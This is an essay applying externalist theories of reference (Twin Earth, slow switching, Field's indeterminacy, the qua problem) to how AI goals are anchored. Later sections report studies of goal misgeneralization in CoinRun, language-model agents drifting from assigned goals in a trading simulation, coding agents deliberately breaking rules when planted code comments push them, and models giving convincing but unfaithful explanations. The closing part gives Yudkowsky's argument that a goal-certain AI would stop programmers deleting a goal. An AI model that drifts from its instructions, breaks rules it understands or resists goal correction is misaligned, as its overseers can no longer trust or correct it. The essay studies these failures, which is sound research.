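Suppose someone moves Oscar from Earth to Twin Earth while he sleeps. He wakes up, drinks a glass of XYZ and calls it "water". PhilPapers' *Externalism and Slow Switching* describes the usual view that his word still refers to H2O just after the move but comes to refer to XYZ over time. Philosophers call this change slow switching, and Oscar never notices it.

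Tyler Burge and Paul Boghossian used such cases to discuss whether externalism allows people to know what they are thinking. Burge argued that when Oscar thinks "I am thinking that water is wet", he can't be wrong about what he is thinking, because "water" refers to the same thing in the thought and in his description of it. Boghossian replied by imagining that Oscar later learns he has been moving between the planets, but not when. Oscar then can't work out whether he was thinking about H2O or XYZ last Tuesday. Since Oscar hasn't forgotten anything, Boghossian concluded that on an externalist view Oscar can't have known at the time either.

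Philosophers also disagree about what happens to the old concept. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, the default interpretation is that the new concept replaces it. Burge and Boghossian both favor the view that Oscar keeps the old concept and gains a second, though he may be unable to tell them apart. Burge thinks memory can preserve the content of an earlier thought, so Oscar could still remember his childhood thoughts about H2O.

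The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) describes a real difference in usage that could lead to a similar switch. What the British call "chicory", Americans call "endive", and vice versa. A British man who can't tell the two salad greens apart could move to Chicago and slowly come to mean by "chicory" what Americans mean, without ever learning that the two usages differ. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* reports a dispute over whether such switches almost never happen or are fairly common.

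Such shifts in reference could easily be common for AI systems, because developers often retrain a system on data from a new place, period or group of users. Suppose a system keeps a log and later reads an old entry, "Keep the tank full of water". If retraining has replaced its concept, it will take the entry to be about XYZ. If retraining has added a concept, it may use either one and be unable to tell which. The system can't find out by checking whether it still means the same thing by "water", because it will frame the question in its current vocabulary and answer yes. Someone would have to check where its training data came from.

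### How much retraining would it take?

Koch's spaceship settlers could take an AI to Twin Earth. Before they leave, they tell it to keep a tank full of water. Its concept of water rests on 1,000 items of information from H2O on Earth. Each year the settlers retrain it on those items plus 300 new ones from the XYZ in the lakes. In the second year, the settlement's chemists agree to call the liquid in the lakes "water". The table shows what the AI's word "water" refers to on three theories, assuming for now that the dominant source is the one that has supplied more items.

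| Rounds of retraining | Items from XYZ | All items | Share from XYZ | First naming | Dominant source | Current experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | H2O | H2O | H2O |
| 1 | 300 | 1,300 | 23% | H2O | H2O | H2O |
| 2 | 600 | 1,600 | 38% | H2O | H2O | XYZ |
| 3 | 900 | 1,900 | 47% | H2O | H2O | XYZ |
| 4 | 1,200 | 2,200 | 55% | H2O | XYZ | XYZ |

On a first-naming theory, retraining never changes the reference, because the chain still leads back to Earth. This is the most stable theory, but it gives the wrong answer about Madagascar. On the expert theory, the reference changes as soon as the chemists change their usage, even if nobody retrains the AI that year. In the table, the AI is assumed to defer to the settlement's chemists. If it deferred to chemists on Earth, its word would still refer to H2O.

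Counting items simplifies Evans's theory. Cappelen and Dever stress that for Evans dominance depends on the weight of the information as well as its quantity. If each item from Earth counted double, perhaps because it came from a careful chemical analysis, XYZ would become dominant only after the seventh round, by 2,100 to 2,000. If each counted half, XYZ would become dominant after the second round, by 600 to 500.

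Cappelen and Dever think the weights depend partly on what interpreters care about. They imagine a system that makes forecasts about "the economy" from data on the whole United States, but comes to rely mainly on the California data. In their view, whether its forecasts are now about California may depend on whether users want precise knowledge of one state or more general knowledge of the country. They accept that reference could shift without anyone adding information. This would make external anchoring rather fragile, because the settlers could change what their old instruction referred to simply by losing interest in Earth.

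Even with fixed weights, a sudden shift is hard to believe. Suppose the AI fills the tank from the lake in both the third and the fourth year. If the reference of "water" changes at 50 percent, the AI fails to carry out the instruction in the third year and succeeds in the fourth, although it does the same thing both times. It seems more natural to say that for some time "water" doesn't refer definitely to either liquid.

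### Terms with no single referent

The philosopher Hartry Field described this kind of indeterminacy in 1973, using Kuhn's example of "mass". Physicists now distinguish a body's rest mass, which doesn't depend on its speed, from its relativistic mass, which increases with speed. A particle moving at 60 percent of the speed of light has a relativistic mass 1.25 times its rest mass. Newton believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, which is true of relativistic mass, and that its mass stays the same however fast it moves, which is true of rest mass. Field argued that nothing about Newton's use of the word made it refer to one rather than the other, so it partially referred to both.

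Newton could still say true things. On Field's account, a sentence with such a term is true if it is true on every permissible reading and false if it is false on every one. "The sun has more mass than the earth" is true on both readings. Newton's claim about momentum is true on one reading and false on the other, so it is neither true nor false. When later physicists settled on rest mass, they narrowed the reference of "mass" instead of moving it to something new. Field's account falls between Kuhn's view of the word and the externalist reply to it.

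The same approach works for goals. If the AI's "water" partially refers to both liquids, an instruction to keep poison out of the water requires it to protect both. Filling the only tank with XYZ would neither clearly fulfill nor clearly fail to fulfill the older instruction. An AI that knew about the indeterminacy could fill one tank with each liquid, or ask the settlers which they wanted. But Oscar's case suggests that the AI might not know about it.

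### The qua problem

In the table, we assumed that H2O and XYZ are separate sources. But every sample of either is also a sample of clear, drinkable liquid from a lake. If the AI's concept was of that broader kind from the start, all 2,200 items come from the same kind of thing and the reference never shifts. We therefore have to decide which kinds the concept could refer to before we can count the items from each.

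Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". A single sample belongs to many kinds, so a causal link to the sample doesn't determine which of those kinds a word refers to. If someone points at a mare and introduces a word for "that kind of animal", the word could refer to mares, horses or mammals. Ostertag's puzzle about water and oxygen is similar, but it concerns a component of the sample rather than a kind the sample belongs to.

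Yang (2017), in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names*, argues that Evans's theory still gives unintuitive results here because it makes reference depend on the dominant causal source. Suppose that early mapmakers got everything they knew about Madagascar from sailors who had visited only its west coast. The west coast would then be at least as good a candidate for the dominant source as the whole island, yet the name refers to the whole island.

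The usual remedy is to say that something about the speakers helps select the kind a word refers to, such as the description "island" or their readiness to correct one another. Devitt and Sterelny, for example, appeal to associated descriptions. But if a description selects the kind, revising the description is another way a system's goal concept might come to refer to a different kind, even if all the system's information still comes from the same samples.

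### Ducks and tumors

Cappelen and Dever raise both problems with examples of software. In one, developers in Oslo train a network on photographs of ducks until its outputs are about ducks, then email a copy to Austin. Cappelen and Dever ask whether the copy, which has never processed a training photograph, belongs to the same chain of reference. It seems to, because its behavior depends on the photographs in the same way as the original's. If the developers had trained the original on geese, the copy would now respond to geese.

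In another example, developers have a network that recognizes Pacific black ducks and want one that recognizes eiders. They use a second program to adjust the network's weights based on a description of an eider's typical coloring, without any new photographs, and the resulting network usually identifies eiders correctly. If the original training still fixed what the outputs referred to, every correctly identified eider would count as a mistaken report of a Pacific black duck. It makes more sense to say that the description changed what the outputs refer to, much as Leverrier's description introduced "Neptune". The description came from people who had seen eiders, so the outputs are still causally connected to eiders.

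Cappelen and Dever's hardest example is a cancer detector. Developers train it on labeled cases, then let it find further patterns in new cases and adjust its categories. Over time, its classifications come to differ from many of the original labels. Cappelen and Dever describe three possible explanations. The detector may have become better than its trainers at finding cancer. Or "cancer" may group different diseases together and separate similar ones, and the detector may now track a more useful category. Or the detector may have drifted to a pattern in blood chemistry that has no medical use.

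Doctors could investigate which explanation is right. Suppose the detector now disagrees with the labels in 80 of the original 1,000 cases. If it has improved, pathologists who re-examine those cases should find that most of the labels were wrong. If it has found a better category, they will probably confirm the labels, but patients it groups together should respond to the same treatments. If it has got worse, the pathologists will confirm the labels and the new groups won't predict anything useful.

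These tests would show what the detector tracks, but not what its output "cancer" refers to. If the detector has improved, there is no reason to say that the reference has changed, just as there was none when chemists corrected people's beliefs about water. If it has become less accurate, a doctor who relies on it will naturally say that it is wrong about cancer, not right about a pattern in blood chemistry.

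The case of the better category is less clear. Doctors might adopt it and keep the word "cancer", as astronomers kept the word "planet" after they decided that Pluto wasn't one. Field's account fits the period before doctors decide, if the old word partially referred to several diseases. Although the detector discovered the category, doctors still have to decide whether to adopt it. Until they do, a patient who reads "no cancer" in a report will take the word in its ordinary sense, and it would be dangerous for the detector to use it in a different one.

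Cappelen and Dever point out that a human researcher who kept using the word "cancer" could change her categories in all the same ways. They suspect that many of these questions have no answer yet, and that people will settle them by deciding how to interpret such systems. Stable patterns of interpretation may exist in a hundred years. This view suits the eider detector fairly well, since little depends on the answer, but is less satisfactory for a system whose instructions people are writing today.

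### When the standard of success changes

In the cancer example, the detector's categories change while people still want it to find cancer. Cappelen and Dever also discuss a bank that changes what it rewards a program for. The bank first trains the program to predict which borrowers will default, and then, since some defaults cost much more than others, to reduce the money lost through its mistakes. Suppose the old version made 40 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, which cost $900,000, and the new version makes 60, which cost $500,000. If the program's "yes" still means that the borrower won't default, the program has become less accurate. Cappelen and Dever suggest that "yes" may now mean that the loan is safe from a costly default, in which case the program's accuracy may not have fallen.

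Next, the bank rewards the program according to the bank's overall financial health. Profits rise, but nobody knows which features of an application the program detects. Cappelen and Dever object to saying that its "yes" now means "this loan will improve the bank's finances", because this confuses what the program detects with why it detects it. If a human adviser said only that he looked for loans that would help the bank, the bank would think he was hiding his method.

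But someone can use a sign without talking about the sign. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a rash is saying that the child has measles, not that the child has a rash. Likewise, the program's "yes" could be about the bank's finances even if the program relies on some unknown feature of applications. The bank would still have good reason to find out what the feature is, since using it may be illegal, or it may stop predicting anything.

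Cappelen and Dever's other objection is more serious. Programmers could let the program change its own scoring method and score it only on how well it chooses among scoring methods. They could then let it change that second score too, and so on. At the limit, they would reward it only for finding certain abstract mathematical structures in the data. At each step, people set a less specific standard and the program fills in more of it. If training anchors a system's outputs through the standard people set, a program that sets most of its own standard has very little external anchoring.

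### Models and the language people speak

The anchors discussed so far are human language and labels that people chose. But people now learn words from AI systems too, so the systems may be changing the language that is supposed to anchor them. *Technohybridism* calls this recursive semantic normalization, and points out that it can happen without anyone retraining a model, as long as people read, repeat and reuse what models write. It cites estimates that by late 2024 models had helped to write about 14 percent of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24 percent in corporate ones. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, implying that authors used a language model on at least 13.5 percent of the 2024 abstracts.

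Written text is poor evidence that people's own vocabulary has changed, because a writer can paste in a word she would never use herself. Researchers have therefore turned to speech. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024) found signs of model influence in talks at machine learning conferences, though less than in the papers' abstracts. But speakers often write out their talks in advance, possibly with a model's help.

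Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) used conversational podcasts to avoid scripted speech in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*. They compared about 11 million words from before 2022 with about 11 million from after it. Of the 20 words they studied that models overuse, 14 became more common, five significantly, and six became less common, two significantly. Overall, use of these words rose moderately, while a comparison group of synonyms showed no significant change. "Delve", the best-known example, rose from 2.93 to 4.30 uses per million words, but this increase was not statistically significant. They leave open whether AI caused the changes.

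In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) make a stronger causal claim. They analyzed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation that a classifier had labeled unscripted. To estimate how common each word that ChatGPT favors would have been without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words whose use had followed a similar trend before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more episodes than estimated between 13 and 18 months after the release. It later fell to 15 percent below the estimate, around the time people began to recognize it as a sign of AI writing. Other words, including "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common than estimated.

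Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures without the chatbot. They used its word 58 percent of the time and the other synonym 23 percent of the time. Because the researchers assigned the synonyms to players at random, this is good evidence that the chatbot caused the difference.

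All these results concern which words people choose, not what the words refer to. Someone who says "mug" because a chatbot did is still talking about a mug. To test for a shift in reference, researchers could have the chatbot apply "mug" only to vessels with handles, then ask players whether vessels without handles are mugs. They would also need to check whether players who had narrowed the word accepted correction from a dictionary. If the players did, the chatbot would have changed their beliefs about mugs, and the word would still have its old reference.

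On Evans's theory, a large amount of machine-written text wouldn't necessarily change what a word refers to, because the dominant source is the thing the information comes from, not whoever wrote it down. If a model learned about aspirin from human reports and then wrote a million sentences about it, aspirin would still be the source of most of the information in them. Reference could shift, however, through errors that bring in information from something else, as Marco Polo's did. A model that confused two drugs with similar names could repeat that error in millions of conversations before anyone noticed.

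### When AI systems are the experts

Cappelen and Dever think AI systems could also join the experts who determine what words mean. If experts can fix the extension of "arthritis" for everyone else, and artificial systems can have contents, they think it is only a small further step to let artificial experts do the same.

Suppose hospitals everywhere come to defer to one diagnostic AI about what counts as cancer, and the AI's goal is to reduce the number of people with cancer. The word's reference is still external to every doctor, but if expert usage alone fixes that reference, it is no longer external to the AI. In that case, the AI couldn't be wrong about who has cancer, and it could make progress toward its goal by applying the word to fewer people.

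Putnam's account of "water" offers some protection against such shifts, because it holds that the word did not refer to XYZ even before there were experts on water's chemistry. If "cancer" works the same way, the AI can be wrong about cancer even when no human doctor would disagree with it. The protection is weaker for "arthritis", since doctors in Burge's second community group ailments differently without making any medical mistake. It may be weaker still for "harm", if the causal facts don't settle whether some cases count as harm.

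The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers have argued that a device can be part of someone's mind if she relies on it constantly and trusts it automatically, as some people do with a phone. Cappelen and Dever suggest that experts, and even the causal chains behind words, might also be part of a speaker's mind in some contexts. Putnam, Kripke and Burge would then be internalists about this extended mind. But counting experts and causal chains as part of the mind doesn't affect who can change a word's meaning. An anchor helps to keep a system's goal fixed only if the system can't move it.

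Deferring to other AI systems may not provide such an anchor. Suppose a hundred copies of the diagnostic AI each defer to the majority of the others. Every copy has an anchor outside itself, and the others can correct a mistake that it alone makes. But if an update gives all of them the same mistake, none of them can correct it. Someone would have to compare their diagnoses with tissue samples, so hospitals would need to keep some pathologists who can identify cancer without the AI.

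## Whether a fixed reference would govern what the AI does

If some pathologists could still identify cancer without the AI, what "cancer" refers to wouldn't depend on the AI, and the AI could be wrong about who has the disease. The objection is that this fixed reference would determine whether the AI was mistaken without preventing the mistake. The AI's actions depend on its weights and inputs, and what doctors mean by a word changes neither unless something in the AI responds to it.

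### Twins who behave alike

Philosophers had a similar dispute about people in the 1980s. Jerry Fodor argued that psychology needs narrow content, which depends only on what is inside a person. Oscar and his double on Twin Earth must therefore share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* sets out his argument in three premises. The first is that beliefs and desires cause behavior because of their content. The second is that a thing's causal powers depend only on its intrinsic properties, those it has whatever its surroundings. The third is that broad content, the kind Putnam and Burge described, depends partly on surroundings. Fodor concluded that if content is to explain behavior, there must be narrow content too.

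The second premise is the controversial one. In its favor, we compare people's strength by what they could lift in the same place, so an astronaut on the Moon isn't stronger than someone on Earth just because she can lift a weight that the other person can't. Similarly, Oscar gets H2O when he turns on the tap and his double gets XYZ, but if they swapped houses, each would get what the other gets now.

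Burge replied that a science can classify things by their surroundings even if all causes act locally. A heart and an organ that pumps waste might be so alike that a surgeon could replace one with the other, yet it would be reasonable to distinguish them because they do different jobs in the bodies they normally belong to. He also argued that David Marr's theory of vision, a leading theory in psychology, already classifies states partly by the environment, though other philosophers dispute his reading of Marr.

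*Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* supports part of Burge's reply with an example about answering machines. A company builds two physically identical machines. One, for single people, plays "I love you", and the other, for the Isle of View Hotel, plays "Isle of View". The sounds are the same, but a linguist would count them as different messages. So two systems can be physically identical without our having to describe their behavior in the same way. Fodor later accepted that some properties that depend on a thing's surroundings, such as being a planet, affect its causal powers. By 1995 he no longer thought narrow content was important for psychology.

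The objection about AI rests only on the fact that two identical programs produce identical outputs given the same inputs and random numbers, so it doesn't depend on Fodor's conclusion. Suppose that two networks with the same weights, one trained on Earth and one on Twin Earth, each control a valve that fills a tank. Burge can say that one fills its tank with water and the other with XYZ, and that these are different actions. But this difference doesn't help an engineer predict when either valve will open. If she moved the Earth network to Twin Earth, it would fill the tank with XYZ just as the local network does, and the only difference would be that the Earth network was making a mistake.

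### Three policies for an AI told to prevent cancer

Suppose a hospital tells an AI to prevent cancer. The AI has learned to think of cancer as a growing lump. It then reads more medicine and learns that the category is confused, because "cancer" covers diseases with different causes and leaves out some illnesses that have the same genetic fault as diseases it includes. The AI also discovers that everyone with this fault responds to the same drug.

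The AI now has three possible policies. It could follow the referent, and try to prevent whatever diseases the hospital's word "cancer" refers to. It could keep to its old stereotype and go on preventing growing lumps. Or it could adopt the better category and prevent illnesses that involve the genetic fault. The table shows which patients it would help under each policy.

| Patient's condition | Follow the referent | Keep the stereotype | Adopt the better category |
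|---|---|---|---|
| Leukemia with the fault, but no lump | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless fatty lump that is growing | No | Yes | No |
| Slow-growing tumor without the fault | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blood disorder with the fault that doctors don't call cancer | No | No | Yes |

Externalists can say that only the first policy does what the hospital asked. If an AI that keeps the stereotype reports that the patient with leukemia has no cancer, its report is false. "Cancer" may have borderline cases, as with the detector whose categories changed during training, but leukemia isn't one of them.

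The AI that adopts the better category can still speak truthfully. It can report that the patient with the slow-growing tumor has cancer, and add that it now works only on illnesses with the genetic fault. It understands what the hospital means by "cancer" but no longer follows the instruction. This might even save more lives, in which case the hospital may want to change the instruction. But that decision depends on what the hospital wants, which a theory of reference can't determine.

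Which policy an AI will follow depends on which of its states guide its actions, so externalism doesn't predict that either. If the state that responds to lumps controls the treatment plan, reading about leukemia may change what the AI writes about cancer without changing whom it treats. An AI that has only seen patients with lumpy, faulty, undisputed cancers would have behaved the same so far under any of the three policies.

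### Wanting whatever "harm" refers to

The first two policies correspond to two kinds of desire. Suppose a woman wants to meet the mayor, Ann. If she wants to meet whoever is mayor, and Ann loses the next election, she will then want to meet the new mayor, but if she wants to meet Ann herself, she will still want to meet Ann. Philosophers call the first desire *de dicto*, because it concerns whatever fits the words, and the second *de re*, because it concerns a particular thing.

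A system told to prevent harm could likewise want to prevent whatever "harm" refers to, or only the kinds of thing it now classes as harm. Until the 1980s, many doctors believed that newborn babies felt little pain, and surgeons sometimes operated on them with little or no anesthetic. Two AIs might learn about harm from hospital records from 1970, which list such operations as harmful only for older patients, and then read the research showing that babies feel pain. If one AI wants to prevent whatever "harm" refers to, the research gives it a reason to ask for anesthetic. If the other wants to prevent only what it classed as harm before reading the research, it can believe the findings without gaining that reason, because operating on babies this way was never among the things it wanted to prevent.

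The first desire seems better here, though it has risks too. If "harm" stopped referring to some things over the years, an AI that wanted to prevent whatever the word currently refers to would stop preventing some of the things its builders worried about. The builders could avoid this by tying the desire to what "harm" referred to when they gave the instruction. The desire must also be about harm itself, not whatever people call harm.

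An AI with this desire might also reach the surprising conclusion that school harms children, and try to keep them at home. If school doesn't harm them, external anchoring makes the AI's conclusion false but doesn't stop the AI from acting on it. An AI with a fixed list would not do this. For a system with a narrow job, such as checking prescriptions against known drug interactions, a list may be the safer choice.

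### Value specifications that stop changing

The fixed list is a simple case of what Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, calls static value specification, which means making a system optimize for a fixed representation of human values, such as a reward function, a written set of principles or a model of people's preferences. Spizzirri thinks this often works for limited tools that people monitor, but can't be enough to keep a more capable and independent system aligned with human values.

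He gives three reasons. Facts about what people choose don't determine what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single scale can rank every outcome. And a fixed encoding won't fit situations that the system itself brings about. He argues that familiar remedies for one of these problems fail because of another. For example, developers might keep several objectives separate instead of adding them up, but this doesn't help if the meanings of the objectives change as the system operates.

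The third reason bears most directly on reference. Spizzirri imagines an AI whose developers train it to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. It later learns to give clear, convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answers. In his view, the concept of transparency has then forked into clear explanation and faithful explanation, and the original encoding doesn't distinguish them. Similarly, developers may train an assistant to get consent, meaning explicit approval. Once users trust it deeply, they approve things they would otherwise have refused. Spizzirri says retraining on new preferences won't solve the problem, because people express those preferences in the old vocabulary.

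In the transparency case, an externalist could instead say that "transparent" already excluded convincing but untrue explanations, as "water" excluded XYZ in 1750, and that the developers' scores failed to check for them. The argument is even stronger for "consent", since courts had long been willing to cancel gifts obtained by exploiting someone's trust. If the words already covered these cases, only the scoring is out of date. Retraining could help, provided the judges can recognize an unfaithful explanation.

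Spizzirri may still be right about words whose past use doesn't settle how they apply to new cases. His main claim also survives the externalist's reply. He says the trouble comes from closure, the point at which a specification stops changing in response to the process it governs. A reward function that developers have frozen is closed, even if the English word they had in mind isn't. The word can apply correctly to a case nobody foresaw, but the system will go on maximizing the frozen reward.

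### An agent that seeks correction

The externalist's best reply to the objection is that some agents, such as Burge's patient and Putnam's Archimedes, treat their own classifications as fallible, and this disposition connects what their concepts refer to with what they do. If an AI also treats its classifications of harm as fallible, looks for cases it may have got wrong and acts on what it finds, then facts about harm can affect its behavior through the people and evidence that correct it.

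Suppose two AIs judge whether 1,000 cases are harmful, and both get the same 40 wrong. One seeks correction, and each month its reviewers find half of its remaining mistakes, so after three months it has 5 left. The other still has 40. We could predict the first AI's behavior next year fairly well by asking what is really harmful, but for the second it would be better to study its original stereotype. Burge's way of sorting states by their surroundings is therefore more useful for predicting an agent that corrects itself than one that doesn't.

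However, a concept can have an external reference without this disposition, as Koch's account allows. The disposition also has to affect the system's motives. Burge's patient can agree that he doesn't have arthritis in his thigh and still want the pain to stop, because he never cared which disease it was. Likewise, an AI might agree that bedsores count as harm and still ignore them, if it is trying to prevent complaints rather than harm.

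Developers would therefore have to make the AI willing to correct the concept that guides its actions. The obvious method is to reward the AI for changing both its classification and its behavior when a reviewer corrects it. But an AI that only wants to please the reviewer would earn the same reward whenever the reviewer is right, so more training of the same kind can't separate wanting to please the reviewer from wanting to correct the concept. Researchers found a simple version of this problem in a video game.

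### The coin and the right-hand end

In CoinRun, a player starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was placed at random in spots the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

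A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), states why training left the goal open. Let *R* be the reward for getting the coin and *R′* the reward for reaching the right-hand end. On every training level,

*R* = *R′*.

Whatever the agent does on these levels, it earns the same under both rewards, so training adjusts the network in the same way. More levels of this kind would provide no evidence about which goal it should learn. The goal it does learn then depends on the network's design and the training method, and Langosco and colleagues expect networks to tend toward whichever goal is easier to learn.

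They call this failure goal misgeneralization and define it by behavior. The agent must get a low reward in the new setting, and its path τ must on average satisfy

*p*agt(τ) > *p*dev(τ),

which means that the path is more probable if the agent is pursuing some goal than if it is a mere device with no goal. One can then ask which goal explains the path best. For instance, the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end, but further experiments favored the simpler explanation that it was moving right. The definition says nothing about what any of the agent's states refer to.

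Nobody gave the agent any words, so it can't have misread "coin", changed its use of the word or disregarded it. A theory of reference can still classify the failure, but the agent runs to the wall whichever theory we apply. On the intended-property theory, the goal was the coin and the agent got it wrong. On the shared-property theory, both the coin and the right-hand end qualify as the goal, so the agent may not have made a mistake.

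In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead, and the agent went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. (They left out occasions when it had to pass through the line to reach the gem.) The yellow line was a sample of both yellow things and lines, and nothing in training showed which kind mattered. This is the qua problem again, but here the network's own tendencies determine what it pursues, regardless of what the designers meant to pick out.

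A little variety in training helps a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go after it in the test. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent whose training coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the agent had to find cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a fairly large area before the agent stopped relying on its location.

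Developers could try something similar with correction. Suppose they train an AI on 1,000 corrections, and a panel of experts later overturns the reviewer's ruling in 20 of them. If the reward follows the panel's rulings, an AI that only pleases the reviewer will lose reward in those 20 cases. This would separate the two goals only in cases where somebody knows that the reviewer was wrong. It would also leave open whether the AI had learned to care about harm or about the panel.

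### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Developers usually tell a language model its goal in words, so a model that departs from the goal may have misread a term, changed its use of the term or disregarded the goal. Suppose a model told to minimize carbon emissions buys shares in an oil company. Researchers could ask it to sort companies by emissions at the start of the task and again after the purchase. If it classed the oil company as clean both times, it misread the term. If it did so only the second time, it changed its use of the term. If it classed the company as dirty both times, it disregarded the goal.

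Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. They put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In each test, they gave the model one goal in its system prompt (its initial instructions), either to maximize profits or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invested in. No investment served both goals. The model then received news and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no direct order to switch. The drift score is the share of the budget that a model invests in line with its goal without this pressure, minus the same share under pressure. Shares of 80 and 60 percent give a score of 0.2. They ran each test with 20 random seeds.

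When the prompt only stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Scores fell significantly when the prompt added that this was the model's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other. Some of the drift under the weaker prompt may therefore have come from misreading how exclusive the goal was, rather than what "profits" or "emissions" referred to. A human manager might also think that a fund told to make money should listen to its investors' complaints about pollution.

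In a harder test, the models first had to pursue profits as a means to reducing emissions, and then notice when it was time to switch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell the old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading for profit. Arike and colleagues also combined this test with outside pressure and asked the models at the end what their goal was. GPT-4o mini gave a goal that departed from its instructions in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-4o mini apparently lost track of its goal, which is different from deciding that "emissions" covers fewer things.

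Further tests suggest that the models were partly copying their own earlier behavior. Replacing the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length caused little drift. Replacing only the models' earlier replies with random strings caused more drift, which increased with the number of replaced replies. Arike and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. But a model that keeps producing gibberish because its earlier replies were gibberish isn't reinterpreting its goal.

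Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, though developers have since released stronger ones. They measured drift at each step as

0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned investment − misaligned investment) / total budget.

A fund with $70 million of its $100 million in the right shares and $30 million in the wrong ones scores 0.3. All the models except GPT-4o mini, which was included for comparison, scored about zero through 30 steps of pressure.

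The newer models did worse when they took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its assigned goal, then let them trade for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the assigned goal. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. When the record included a longer task in which the goal switched, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the others put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones.

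The models that named the right goal but didn't achieve it had neither misread it nor changed its terms. It is harder to say whether they disregarded it or couldn't work out how to act on it. GPT-5 mini did much better once the prompt stated that it had to use the whole budget, including the shares it already held, so it had partly misread its task under an earlier prompt. Here too, it misunderstood how much the instruction required.

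Menon and colleagues also had the models sort patients in an emergency room. The system prompt told them to put insured patients first, and the pressure came from administrators' messages and the deaths of patients who were waiting. Most of the newer models kept to the instruction. The reference of "insured" was clear, but many people would prefer an AI that disregarded this goal and treated the sickest first. A low drift score shows that a model keeps to its assigned goal, which is desirable only if the goal is a good one.

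### Coding agents that break a rule they understand

The clearest evidence of disregard comes from Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave three models 12 programming tasks and a rule to follow throughout. One rule required the agent to send out user records with the "anonymize" setting off, on the grounds that the company had a legal agreement allowing this. In some runs, the code contained comments opposing the rule, ranging from a colleague's casual advice to a notice about a privacy audit. Saebo and colleagues ran each version ten times. A program checked the code for violations, and another language model judged whether the agent had planned them.

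GPT-5 mini never broke the rule about user records without the comments, but broke it nearly every time with them. It followed the opposite rule, to protect privacy, much more consistently, even when comments argued for more useful data. In another version, the rule told it to save time by skipping a security check. Under pressure from the comments, it was breaking this rule in every run by the ninth task, and the judge found that it had planned all of these violations. Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave way to comments about privacy, but rarely broke any rule without such pressure. In some runs, Grok Code Fast 1 instead told the user openly that it was exporting records without making them anonymous.

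A setting that is either on or off leaves almost no room for misreading or for a gradual change of use. The agents knew what the rule required and did something else. In a different test, the rule was to write passwords directly into the code. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it increasingly often even without pressure, but the judge didn't find that they had planned to. Saebo and colleagues suggest that these may have been failures of ability. Since the same kind of violation can be deliberate or accidental, counting violations won't show which it was.

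Saebo and colleagues caution that their programs were small and the rules somewhat contrived. The agents may also have had reason to think a rule no longer applied, since some comments supposedly came from the company's lawyers or security staff. They would then have been judging whose instructions to follow, which a theory of reference doesn't settle either.

This is a problem for the reply that an AI should seek correction, because a comment about a failed privacy audit looks like a correction that a fallible agent should take seriously. Saebo and colleagues point out that someone who can edit the code could invent a security problem to stop an agent from following a legitimate instruction. An agent that ignored every comment would avoid this trick, but it would also ignore a true warning that its work was harming someone. To tell true warnings from invented ones, it would have to check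 with the auditors or someone else who knows whether the audit took place.

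## Designs that define an AI's objective by something outside it

An AI will check with the auditors only if it has something to gain from their answer. Rewarding it for accepting corrections may only teach it to please whoever corrects it. Some researchers have therefore proposed defining the AI's goal as something outside the AI that it doesn't yet fully know, which would give it a reason to find out more.

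### Treating a goal as a hypothesis

Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early proposal of this kind in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He starts with an AI that is certain of its goals. Suppose it has three, and its programmers want to delete the third. If the AI lets them, it will later work toward only two of its present goals instead of all three, so stopping them better serves the goals it has now.

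Yudkowsky's remedy, which he calls external reference semantics, is to make the AI treat its goals as hypotheses that could be wrong. He calls the ultimate goal "Friendliness" and distinguishes three ways the AI might understand its task:

1. Achieve whatever its memory contains under the heading "Friendliness".
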